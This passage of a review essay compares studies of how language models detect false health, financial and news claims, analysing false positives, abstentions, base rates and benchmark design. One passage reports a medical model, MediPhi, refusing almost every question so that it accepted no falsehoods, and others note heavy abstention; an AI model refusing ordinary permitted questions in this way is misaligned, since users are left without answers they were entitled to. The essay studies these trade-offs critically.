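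*AdversaRiskQA* covers health, finance and law, which are all high-stakes subjects, and has no comparison group of low-stakes subjects such as gossip or sport. It also has no scored prompts with true premises, so a higher score could reflect better knowledge or just a stronger tendency to object. Szelestey and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B the same questions without the false premises, but only to test whether the premises made the rest of its answers less accurate. Health answers averaged 8.5 correct facts with the false premises and 9.3 without them, while finance answers averaged about 7.2 either way. Neither difference was significant.

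The test shows that models from 2025 often fail to challenge confident false premises in subjects where that can matter. GPT-5 failed to do so on about one prompt in ten overall. The test also suggests that difficulty matters at least as much as subject. The average fell by 20 points between basic and advanced finance, while finance and health differed by 12 points or less at the same level.

### Real entertainment news called fake

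Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested the opposite error, calling real news fake. The articles came from GossipCop, a collection of real and fake stories mostly about celebrities. Lai selected 1,421 real entertainment articles, many on low-stakes matters such as a couple's holiday or an actor's divorce, and 379 real articles classed as hard news. Four models current in early 2026 read the text of each article, without access to search, and classified it as "real" or "fake".

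Every article in this comparison was real, so every "fake" verdict was a false positive. The table shows how often each model made that error.

| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are too large to attribute to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of about 5 to 13 points for GPT-5.2 and 7 to 13 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other two models made few errors of this kind and showed no clear difference between the groups. Bias against entertainment news is therefore present in some language models but not all.

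These are errors on true, mostly low-stakes items, so they cannot show whether a model would miss a dangerous falsehood. A reader who is wrongly told that an actor's divorce was made up comes to little harm, though the publisher may suffer more if a platform uses the verdict to hide the article. The errors still matter when comparing detection rates. A model that tends to label gossip fake will probably catch more false gossip too, so it could appear better at detecting low-stakes falsehoods even if it is no better at telling true gossip from false.

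Although DeepSeek-V3.2 often called real articles fake, it identified only 51% of the 347 fake entertainment articles Lai gave it. Lai did not report the equivalent figure for fake hard news, or for the other three models. Without those figures, the low false-positive rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash don't establish whether they are good at telling real articles from fake ones, because a model that called every article real would have a false-positive rate of zero.

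The hard-news group was not high-stakes either. It included reports that the Oscars had new rules to prevent an envelope mix-up, that a toxicology report had found a high level of fentanyl in the singer Prince's body, and that the actor Rose McGowan faced an arrest warrant. Lai describes these articles as a comparison group within one collection, not as a sample of serious journalism. The study compares two styles of reporting on similar subjects, so it provides little evidence of how the models would treat true medical advice or a genuine warning from a bank.

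### The style-swap test

Entertainment articles might look fake to a model because of how they are written. To test this, Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles in the plainer style of hard news while keeping the main facts. All four models then judged both versions. If gossipy writing caused the errors, many of them should have disappeared when the models judged the rewritten articles.

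GPT-5.2 called 11 of the original articles fake and 16 of the rewritten ones. It corrected two earlier errors but made seven new ones, a difference small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five articles fake in each version, correcting three errors and making three new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 went from one error to two, and Gemini 3 Flash from none to one.

This is evidence that style is not the whole explanation, but it does not rule style out. The rewritten articles averaged 139 words, compared with 231 for the originals, and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. Shorter articles with fewer names could look less credible, which might offset any benefit from the plainer style. Fifty articles are also too few to reveal a small improvement. When Lai examined the models' stated reasons for 85 errors, the most common was that claims about private life are hard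 to verify.

Changing the prompt had more effect on one of the models. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, the model corrected 77 of 155 false positives. Its detection rate for fake entertainment articles changed little, from 51% to 54%. In a smaller trial, the same instruction corrected only three of GPT-5.2's 33 errors and led it to reject seven articles it had previously accepted. At least for some models, a single sentence in the prompt can change the size of a gap between subjects.

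The models were also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3.2 first called 249 real entertainment articles fake. When Lai reran the same prompt, with the temperature still at zero, it changed its verdict on 94 of them. The overall false-positive rate may have changed much less, since the second run would probably have flagged some real articles that the first had not. But a user who checked an article only once could have got the opposite answer on another day.

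### Fact-checked claims sorted by topic

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, using 61,514 claims from professional fact-checkers' archives. The claims were in 30 languages and dated from 2007 to 2024. The researchers sorted them into five topics: politics and governance (25%), society and culture (24%), economy and environment (21%), health and pandemics (17%), and conflict and security (13%). Five models from 2023 and 2024 judged every claim from memory and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

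The May 2024 version of GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Since it judged only 57% of them, the 73% must refer to the claims it judged. The last column below shows the share of all claims that each model judged correctly, calculated on the same basis.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on judged claims | Correct verdicts, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
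| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model, gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o but also many more wrong ones. GPT-4o abstained more often, which might well be preferable for high-stakes claims. Saju and colleagues reported abstentions by language and type of claim but not by topic, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o abstained more often on health than on politics.

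Their error rates by topic cover only a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of claims about health and pandemics. Each topic had more than 10,000 claims, so chance cannot explain the 15-point gap, but differences in the mix of claims could.

An error rate counts both the false claims that a model accepted and the true claims that it rejected. Many models make one of these errors much more often than the other. In Lu and Setiawan's tests, for example, Qwen3-14B detected 85% of false claims but accepted only 42% of true ones. A model with those rates on every topic would be wrong on 22% of health claims if 84% of them were false, and on 37% of economic claims if 49% of them were false. These shares of false claims are invented, but they reproduce the published gap almost exactly, even though the model is no worse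 at economics than at health.

Such a difference in the shares is plausible because fact-checkers often investigate politicians' statistics about jobs or growth, some of which turn out to be correct, but may publish on health rumours mainly to debunk them. The same effect might help explain why GPT-4o did better on claims from after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). Settling this would require the detection rate and the false-positive rate for each topic.

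Other features of the claims affected accuracy as much as topic did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 41% of claims stated as facts and 21% of those expressed as opinions, and all five models did 10 to 19 points worse on claims stated as facts. If economic claims are more often stated as facts, that would widen the gap. The distinction is debatable, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned the labels, and it labeled as opinion a claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must therefore have come from a laboratory. Human checkers still agreed with 48 of the 50 labels they reviewed.

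Language made an even bigger difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate was 50% in Serbian and 12.5% in Dutch. In a regression, the odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% for each year by which a claim was more recent, which would nearly double the odds over seven years. Claims about COVID-19 all date from the end of the period, which gives the health topic an advantage unrelated to health. Saju and colleagues report regression results for age, language, type of claim and the fact-checkers' rating, but no adjusted effect of topic.

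Two of their examples show how poorly the topics track financial risk. A claim that Serbia's agricultural exports had risen by 40% in early 2011 was filed under economy and environment. It was true, and GPT-3.5 Turbo called it false, but few people could lose money through that error. A claim that Alfamart, an Indonesian shop chain, was donating 6,000 coupons to help fight COVID-19 was filed under society and culture, although scammers often use such offers as bait. Fact-checkers had rated it false, but GPT-4o gave no verdict and the other four models called it true.

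### Sensitive political topics

*Fact-checking with Generative AI* (Kuznetsova, Vitulano and colleagues, 2025) separated true, false and mixed statements, which makes its results more useful for judging detection. The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 (ChatGPT 4, Google Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B) on 16,513 political statements that professional journalists had already checked. They used software to find the topics in the statements, then regression to estimate how topic and choice of model affected the verdicts.

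ChatGPT 4 and Gemini were the most accurate, though overall performance was modest. The models identified false statements more reliably than other kinds. This advantage was greatest when the subject was sensitive, as with social issues, COVID-19 or disputes in American politics. Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest this may be due to the guardrails developers add to make models careful on such topics.

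Of the results on several subjects, this result comes closest to showing that models detect more falsehoods when the stakes are high. But a sensitive topic is one that people argue about, which does not mean that a false belief about it leads to injury or loss. Many false statements about American politicians would not lead someone who believed them to do anything harmful. COVID-19 is a better example because a false claim about a vaccine or remedy can affect what people do about their health. However, fact-checkers debunked the false claims about COVID-19 so widely that the models might have learned the answers directly. Guardrails could also make a model more likely to call any statement on a sensitive subject false, which would raise its detection rate but also cause more errors on true statements.

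### Health and finance in conflicting results

A third set of results by topic also shows better performance on health than on finance. *FACT-AUDIT* (2025) describes a system in which software agents write fact-checking questions and adapt them as the test proceeds. Its breakdown by topic uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as an example. The model did worst on politics, where it scored 53% on a measure of failure, followed by finance and law. It did better on healthcare, science and the environment. Because the questions adapt, a high failure rate could partly reflect how persistently the agents tested a topic. Results from one small model are also weak evidence that larger models would show the same order.

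The three comparisons of health with finance or the economy are hard to combine because their tasks and material differ so much. Models did better on finance than on health when correcting errors about textbook facts, but worse on the economy than on health when judging public claims, many of which were presumably about specific figures from a particular country and year. A model might recall what compound interest does more easily than it recalls Serbia's exports. None of this material resembles the messages that usually cost people their savings.

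Newer models may also give different results. The most recent models in these five studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released several more. *GauntletScore* (2026), a November paper on fact-checking software, cites a public ranking of newer models on a related task, summarising a document accurately. In that ranking, from late October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added something the document did not support in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries (the hallucination rate). The paper's own test measures whether software can tell if a given document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and an unreliable document can support a false claim. Neither set of figures compares high-stakes with low-stakes falsehoods.

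The table below sets out what each of the five studies can be used to compare.

| Study | Models | What it compares | What it does not compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szelestey and colleagues | GPT-5, two GPT-OSS and three Qwen3 models (2025) | Correction of false premises in health, finance and law, at two levels of difficulty | High-stakes with low-stakes subjects; false premises with true ones; textbook errors with scams |
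| Lai | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash (current in early 2026) | False-positive rates on real entertainment and real hard news | Detection rates for the two kinds of news; articles with different potential for harm |
| Saju and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama 3.1 models and Mixtral 8x7B (2023–2024) | Accuracy and abstention across models and languages; error rates by topic for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Detection, false-positive and abstention rates by topic; claims with different potential for harm |
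| Kuznetsova and colleagues | ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (2023–2024) | Verdicts on true, false and mixed political statements, by topic | Political statements with scams or celebrity rumours; sensitive topics with harmful claims |
| *FACT-AUDIT* | Qwen2.5-7B (2024), for the results by topic | Failure rates on topics including politics, finance, law and healthcare | The same topics in larger models; harmful with harmless claims on one topic |

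## Testing detection of false health claims

Results vary widely even when tests cover only health claims. In one study, language models accepted 46% of the false instructions that doctors had planted in hospital notes but only 9% of the false claims in Reddit posts. Whether a model catches a false health claim may depend on how familiar the claim is, what text surrounds it and how the user phrases the question. Few researchers have varied one of these factors while holding the others constant.

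### False instructions in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published that study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They used real discharge notes, which hospitals write when patients go home. Two physicians added one invented recommendation to the advice section of each note, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, HealthManagement's account of the study. One recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Others were to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.

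Physicians also chose 140 examples of health misinformation from more than 760 forum posts. A third set was 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote to contain misinformation.

The models had to say whether each text contained incorrect or invented medical information. When the researchers asked this neutrally, the models accepted about 32% of the false content overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. The models therefore detected at most 54% of the false content in the notes and 91% in the posts, and less if they sometimes declined to answer. Acceptance was also low for the simulated scenarios.

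Most accounts describe a study of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York medical school that led the work, gives nine models and over a million prompts.

### Why the notes might be harder

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites the study as evidence of "clinical language shielding", in which medical terminology makes a false claim look credible.

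The comparison between notes and posts is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the false claims differed as well as the style. An article on the website Science-Based Medicine describes the same false claims as appearing in both styles, but the physicians invented the errors in the notes and collected the Reddit posts from real discussions. The posts contained common rumours that had probably been debunked many times, and a model could have learned to reject them from those debunkings. Few people are likely to have written about the invented errors, such as activating a laxative with hot water.

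The simulated scenarios are also evidence against the idea that clinical language alone explains the models' errors on discharge notes. Physicians wrote the scenarios to be realistic and clinically relevant, yet the models accepted few of their falsehoods. One remaining difference is that each discharge note contained a single false instruction among genuine ones, so the model had to notice which one was wrong. The errors planted in the notes may also have been subtler than those in the scenarios.

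To test the effect of style alone, researchers could write each falsehood both as a line in a discharge note and as a forum post. If models still accepted far more of the falsehoods in notes, the style or setting would be responsible. Raters could also score each planted instruction for potential harm. Drinking milk instead of seeking help for internal bleeding could be dangerous, while avoiding oranges before a blood test would do little damage. Comparing how often models accept more and less harmful instructions would measure the effect of stakes much more directly than comparing notes with posts.

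Every prompt contained misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, so the study could not measure how often the models rejected true medical advice. A model that treated all Reddit posts as false would have scored perfectly on that set.

### How the wording of the question changed the answer

Omar and colleagues also presented each text with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the falsehood or made no significant difference. The appeal to popularity, in which they wrote that many people supported the claim, had the largest effect. It cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight.

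Two arguments raised acceptance slightly, to 35% when the prompt described an experienced clinician endorsing the claim and to 34% with a "slippery slope" argument that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Both raised acceptance of the false instructions in discharge notes but made little difference to the Reddit posts. In the simulated scenarios, acceptance rose with the clinician's endorsement and, to a lesser extent, with circular reasoning.

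These comparisons hold the medical content constant, unlike the comparison between notes and posts. They suggest that a doctor's stated endorsement has a small effect, about 3 points on average, compared with the 37-point gap between notes and posts. Even the 3 points may not all come from the endorsement. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains an error, while the endorsement prompt asks whether the statement is correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would accept more falsehoods under the second wording, even if the endorsement had no effect.

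Bad health advice often includes phrases like "everyone says this works," so the appeal to popularity may simply have made the models more likely to reject any claim that followed, true or false.

### Large differences between models

Models also varied widely around the 32% average. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while the worst models accepted up to 63.6%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, was near the high end.

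Model size explains part of the difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. But GPT-OSS-20B, a mid-sized model, accepted the smallest share of any model that gave usable answers.

Extra medical training did not reliably help, and medically trained models often did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question, so a low acceptance rate alone does not show that a model is useful.

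### Cancer misinformation on Reddit

Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, included posts without misinformation in their test, so they could report false alarms as well as detection. They collected 243,538 posts from 24 Reddit communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. They then removed posts that were empty, very short, deleted or written by automated accounts, which left 134,213.

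Because a random sample would have contained very little misinformation, the researchers used a Qwen model to search all the posts for likely examples. Three more models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) then judged the posts that Qwen had flagged and an equal number that it had not. The researchers drew 200 posts that all four models had flagged and 200 that all four had cleared. Two cancer specialists labelled the 400 posts, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 161 posts contained misinformation, 235 did not and four were unclear.

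The researchers tested 21 models on these posts, except for ten that they used as examples in prompts. They reported weighted F1, which is like macro F1 but gives more weight to the more common label. Without examples in the prompt, the three strongest models all scored about 0.89. GPT-5.5 detected 91% of the misinformation, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash each detected 97%. With a few examples, GPT-4o and Gemini reached 98%.

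Some of the other models show the trade-off between catching misinformation and wrongly flagging other posts. Without examples, GPT-5.4-nano caught nearly all the misinformation but also flagged almost 60% of the other posts. With two examples of each label, GPT-5-nano wrongly flagged 16% of the other posts but caught only 76% of the misinformation.

The detection rates are high partly because the researchers classed a post as likely misinformation only if four models flagged it. This excluded subtle misinformation that even one of the four missed. The 98% is therefore a good estimate of how often GPT-4o and Gemini catch misinformation that other models also recognise, but it probably overestimates how often they catch cancer misinformation in general.

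The test was also poor at distinguishing strong models. GPT-5.5 is almost two years newer than GPT-4o, but its best F1 score was 0.896, compared with 0.891 for GPT-4o. Most of the misinformation was designed to be easy to detect, so a better model had little room to score higher.

### What happens when misinformation is rare

On the test, GPT-4o caught 153 of 156 posts with misinformation and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 234. These counts, calculated from the published rates, give a precision of 79%. The researchers then ran GPT-4o and Gemini on the 133,813 posts that no specialist had labelled.

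| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on the test | 98% | 98% |
| False-positive rate on the test | 17% | 17% |
| Posts flagged in the full collection | 2,933 (2.2%) | 3,680 (2.8%) |
| Flagged posts that the other model also flagged | 1,730 (59%) | 1,730 (47%) |

A false-positive rate of 17% would have produced more than 22,000 false alarms in the full collection. Each model flagged fewer than 4,000 posts in total, so its false-positive rate there must have been below 3%. The way the researchers chose the test posts probably explains the difference. Four models had flagged 200 of the test posts, but the specialists did not clearly identify misinformation in at least 39 of those. GPT-4o and Gemini probably made most of their false alarms on such posts, which are much less common on Reddit than in the test.

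Even a false-positive rate below 3% can result in low precision when misinformation is rare. Nobody knows the true base rate here, but the overlap between the posts the two models flagged suggests how high it could be. If each model really caught 98% of the misinformation in the full collection, at least 96% of it would be among the 1,730 posts that both flagged. The collection could then contain at most about 1,800 misinformation posts, so GPT-4o's precision could be no higher than about 60% and Gemini's no higher than about 48%.

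Precision would be higher if many of the posts that only one model flagged did contain misinformation. But the other model would have missed those posts, so its detection rate would be lower. If all 4,883 posts flagged by either model contained misinformation, GPT-4o would have caught at most 60% of the misinformation posts and Gemini at most 75%. The two models therefore cannot both have kept their 98% detection rate and a precision near 79% on the full collection.

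Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed only the 1,730 posts that both models had flagged, which they call high-confidence misinformation. They warn against treating these posts' share of the total, 1.29%, as the true prevalence. Requiring models to agree reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. Of 200 test posts that four models had all flagged, at least 39 did not clearly contain misinformation, so precision was about 80% at most. A forum that removed posts on this basis would delete some patients' legitimate questions and experiences.

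GPT-4o flagged only 2.2% of the posts in the full collection, which suggests that its performance in the study by Omar and colleagues was not the result of distrusting everything on Reddit. This evidence is not conclusive, because many people in cancer communities are asking for support and make no doubtful medical claim.

The specialists also rated the risk of each post that contained misinformation, but they often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.30 for risk, compared with 0.85 for whether a post contained misinformation. The models did even worse at rating risk, with a best F1 score of 0.40. Anyone who used these ratings to compare detection of high-risk and low-risk posts would put many posts in the wrong group.

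### Harm and inaccuracy in pregnancy videos

Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, asked models about harm and accuracy separately. They searched TikTok for 56 questions about pregnancy and the months around it, and took the top six videos for each. Clinicians marked passages that contained health information and labelled each for accuracy and harm. The researchers kept 409 passages on which at least two clinicians agreed. About 30% were inaccurate and 16% harmful.

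Not all the inaccurate passages were harmful. One creator advised eating vegetables to make a baby smarter, which is unsupported but harmless. Another promoted a "fertility cocktail", which the clinicians considered harmful.

Four models judged transcripts of the passages and of whole videos. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows the score a program would get by calling everything accurate and harmless.

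| | Passages: accuracy | Passages: harm | Videos: accuracy | Videos: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 80.3 | 84.7 | 68.4 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2 | 81.3 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 74.4 |
| Always "accurate" and "harmless" | 69.9 | 83.8 | 59.4 | 66.7 |

All four models scored higher on harm than on accuracy, and Balloli and colleagues conclude that most models detect harm better than inaccuracy. If that were right, high stakes might help detection, because a model that recognised a claim as dangerous could examine it more carefully.

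The scores do not support that conclusion. Harmful passages were rarer than inaccurate ones, so a program that always gave the most common answer would score 83.8% on harm. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B scored below that, and Gemini beat it by only 5 points. When judging whether passages were accurate, all four models beat the equivalent program, by 7 to 17 points. Compared with these programs, the models therefore did better on accuracy than on harm when judging passages. On whole videos, three of the four models also beat the program by more on accuracy than on harm, while Qwen3-14B beat it by about 8 points on both.

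Judging harm is also a different task from detecting a harmful falsehood. A model might call the fertility cocktail false without labelling it dangerous, or call it dangerous for the wrong reason. A researcher could test whether stakes affect detection by comparing how often a model calls harmful and harmless inaccurate passages inaccurate. *RELIANCE* has suitable labels, and all its passages concern related subjects. But it contains only about 66 harmful falsehoods and 57 harmless ones, assuming that every harmful passage was also inaccurate, and reliably finding a 10-point gap would take about 200 of each.

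Moderation models, which developers use to block unsafe content, can also react to the wrong cues. Balloli and colleagues tested three of these models, and one classified as violence a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel.

### Whole videos compared with single passages

Three of the models scored 10 to 13 points lower when judging the accuracy of whole videos instead of passages, while Gemini scored only 3 points lower. A model asked whether a whole video contains misinformation has to find the doubtful claim, which a user who quotes the claim has already done. The errors planted in discharge notes present a similar problem, since the false instruction appears among true ones.

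Some of the drop may come from the labels. Clinicians agreed on the accuracy of passages 83% of the time on average, but only 68% of the time for whole videos. They disagreed, for example, about whether hot baths are dangerous in pregnancy.

The video results also rest on a small sample. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 133 videos, which gives each score a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on harm than on accuracy by only two videos. The drop for the three weaker models is too large and consistent to attribute to the small sample, so users have a practical reason to quote the specific claim they want checked.

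### An older model and human annotators

In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (*JMIR Infodemiology*, 2026), Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with a panel of 18 university students, using posts from X on a range of subjects, including health and politics. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, was right 67.2% of the time, and the students averaged 70.1%.

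The 3-point gap is too small to show that people did better. The published figures correspond to 61 posts, 44 of them false, so each post accounts for 1.6 points. The researchers also chose the student panel partly for how well its members identified misinformation in these posts, which would favour the students.

Neither score was good. Calling every post false would have been right 72% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo detected 36 of the 44 false posts (82%) but also rejected 12 of the 17 true ones. The students detected 92% of the false posts, and their precision implies that they wrongly rejected about nine in ten true ones. GPT-4 Turbo did reach 72% when told to reason step by step, which only equals the score for calling everything false. (The paper's abstract attributes the 67.2% to this method, but its detailed results give 72.1%.)

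Wojtczak and colleagues suggest that models are better at detecting clear factual errors, especially those that pose an immediate risk to public health. But they did not compare detection rates at different levels of risk, and two of their three detailed examples of failure were health posts. GPT-4 Turbo is also too old for its score to be a useful estimate of what current models can do.

### Which health falsehoods models catch and miss

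Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, and a single score for detecting health misinformation would hide the 30-point range in their results. The model caught 98% of the cancer posts in the Reddit test, at most 89% of the falsehoods in the notes, forum posts and clinical scenarios, and 68% of the false posts from X. The studies used different prompts and versions of the model, and the posts from X were not all about health.

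Models most reliably catch familiar falsehoods that are stated outright. For example, a post saying that a herb cures cancer contains a specific claim that many doctors and journalists have already debunked. Models also did fairly well at correcting false health statements inside questions, although the best model, GPT-5, missed about one in eight of the advanced examples in *AdversaRiskQA*.

Models have more trouble with false health claims told as personal stories. In the study by Wojtczak and colleagues, one person promoted raw vegetable juice as a treatment for serious illness. The students generally recognised this as misinformation, and several worried that it might discourage people from seeking medical care, but the models treated it as a personal account or opinion. The models also missed a false claim about pregnancy framed as a surprising discovery. The researchers chose these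 two posts because the models had failed on them, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

The cancer specialists also disagreed about similar posts, including one from a person who asked whether an Epsom salt bath might help an inflamed prostate and another from a person who reported that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, had shrunk theirs. The first person may not have been making a claim at all. Such cases are common in cancer communities. Among the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, a model classified 32% as questioning the misinformation and a further 20% as accepting it while also asking questions. The test set probably contained too few of the most ambiguous posts, because four models had to agree on a post for it to be included.

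Models also miss falsehoods that arrive as instructions or requests. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how models may agree to illogical requests about drugs. The notes in the study by Omar and colleagues came with an explicit instruction to look for errors. A model asked only to summarise a discharge note might catch fewer, since the user has not asked whether its advice is true.

The most dangerous false claims are not consistently easier or harder for models to detect than other false claims. Several models endorsed a Reddit claim that certain foods were equivalent to prescription blood thinners, which could lead a patient to stop taking a medicine that prevents strokes. They also accepted the low-stakes instruction about citrus fruit.

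Results by medical topic are similarly mixed. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five topics, all designed to draw out bad advice (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Could Do More Harm Than Good, Study Warns*. This may not mean that models do better when the stakes are high. An unproven stem-cell treatment can also harm patients and use up their savings, and vaccines and cancer may be the topics with the most corrections in the models' training data. The study also graded advice, which is a different task from judging whether a stated claim is false.

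The language of a health claim may affect detection as much as its topic. The cancer study and *RELIANCE* used only English material. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation. Of those papers, 72% used only English text, and two examined detection in several languages or across them. A myth that doctors have long debunked in English may have few corrections in Bangla, and false claims about a local remedy may have none in any language. High detection rates on English-language myths are therefore weak evidence that a model will detect myths when people ask about health in other languages.

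## Testing detection of false financial claims and scams

A false financial claim can be a statement, such as a wrong profit figure in a news report, or part of a scam message. Researchers usually test these separately, with very different results. In one test, no model did much better than chance at telling altered financial news from real news. In another, five of nine models detected more than 90% of scam messages, but four of those five recognised fewer than half of the legitimate messages as safe.

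### How RFC-BENCH alters financial news

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RFC-BENCH, a test of 1,826 pairs of news paragraphs. One paragraph in each pair is real financial news that appeared on Yahoo Finance between April and December 2025. The other is a version that GPT-4.1 rewrote to change its meaning while keeping it believable. The table lists the four kinds of change, with an example of each from the paper.

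| Change | Pairs | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 532 | A share price rose by 5% | It fell by 5% |
| Number | 703 | Revenue grew by 8% | Revenue grew by 28% |
| Tone | 253 | Experts think a share is among the best investments for 2026 | Experts urge investors to put everything into it at once |
| Cause | 338 | New tariffs reduced profits | Rising material costs reduced profits |

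To make changes like the one from 8% to 28%, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to edit only the numbers and add no new facts or names. If the result was much shorter or longer than the original, software prompted the model to try again. A financial analyst then corrected or removed faulty rewrites, and a second expert checked a sample. Two more people judged whether each rewrite had followed the rules, and the team left out those whose labels remained in doubt. The team kept 703 of the 775 number changes that reached this stage.

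Someone who believed the higher figure might pay too much for the company's shares. Yet a reader can't spot the error from the sentence alone, because some companies do grow by 28%.

### Scores with and without the original

Fifteen models were given single paragraphs, half of which had been altered, and labelled each one true or false without access to the original text or a search engine. In a separate task, they were given both versions of a paragraph and named the kind of change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

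| Model | One paragraph: true or false? | Both versions: which change? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 53.6 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 97.7 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 50.0 | 38.5 |

The best score on single paragraphs was 53.6%. Adding examples to the prompt raised scores slightly, to 58.4% for GPT-4.1 and 57.5% for GPT-5 Mini. A model built to detect financial misinformation, FMDLlama, scored 51.8%. These scores exclude replies with no usable verdict, which made up about 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies.

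Models scored much higher when they had both versions, but they only had to identify how one had been altered, not whether it had been. The scores therefore do not show that models detect false figures once they have the right source. A better test of retrieval would provide the original article and a paragraph that might or might not match it, then ask whether the paragraph was accurate.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a financial professional on 80 single paragraphs. The professional got about 71% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the task is solvable and that the models' low scores reflect their own limitations. This is only partly convincing. The professional scored 90% on changes of direction but 50% on changed numbers, no better than guessing. Changed numbers make up 38% of the full test but only a quarter of these 80 paragraphs. With the full test's mix, the professional's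 score would be about 69%, still well above any model's. But this is one person's result, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and for many of the changed numbers, the paragraph may contain no clue that the number is wrong.

An accuracy near 50% can also result from a strong preference for one answer. GPT-5.2's published averages imply that it correctly classified 78% of the paragraphs with one label and only 13% of those with the other. The averages don't show whether it accepted most of the altered news or rejected most of the real news, and these errors have different consequences for an investor.

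The models accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones. One accepted a story about McDonald's earnings that had invented figures but read like a Reuters report. Models also rejected forecasts they could not verify, such as a report that Tesla's earnings would fall by nearly 30% in 2025. Some treated an earlier date as the present and doubted news about later events. A model without search will often have this problem with financial news, because the figures people act on are usually recent.

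### The same claim with different investor scenarios

MFMDScen, from *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model's verdict on a claim changes with the investor it role-plays. It uses 144 financial claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 121 false and 23 true. The researchers translated the English claims into Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and asked 22 models to label each one true or false.

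The models judged each claim on its own, then again after reading a short scenario. In one scenario, the model was a retail investor (a private person investing their own money) who had sold an investment at a loss the week before. In another, the investor had once made money by following friends into an investment, and the same friends were now buying something new. Others made the model a fund manager or company owner, placed it in a particular market, or gave it an ethnicity and religion. The researchers measured the effect of a scenario as the F1 score with the scenario minus the score without it, separately for true and false claims.

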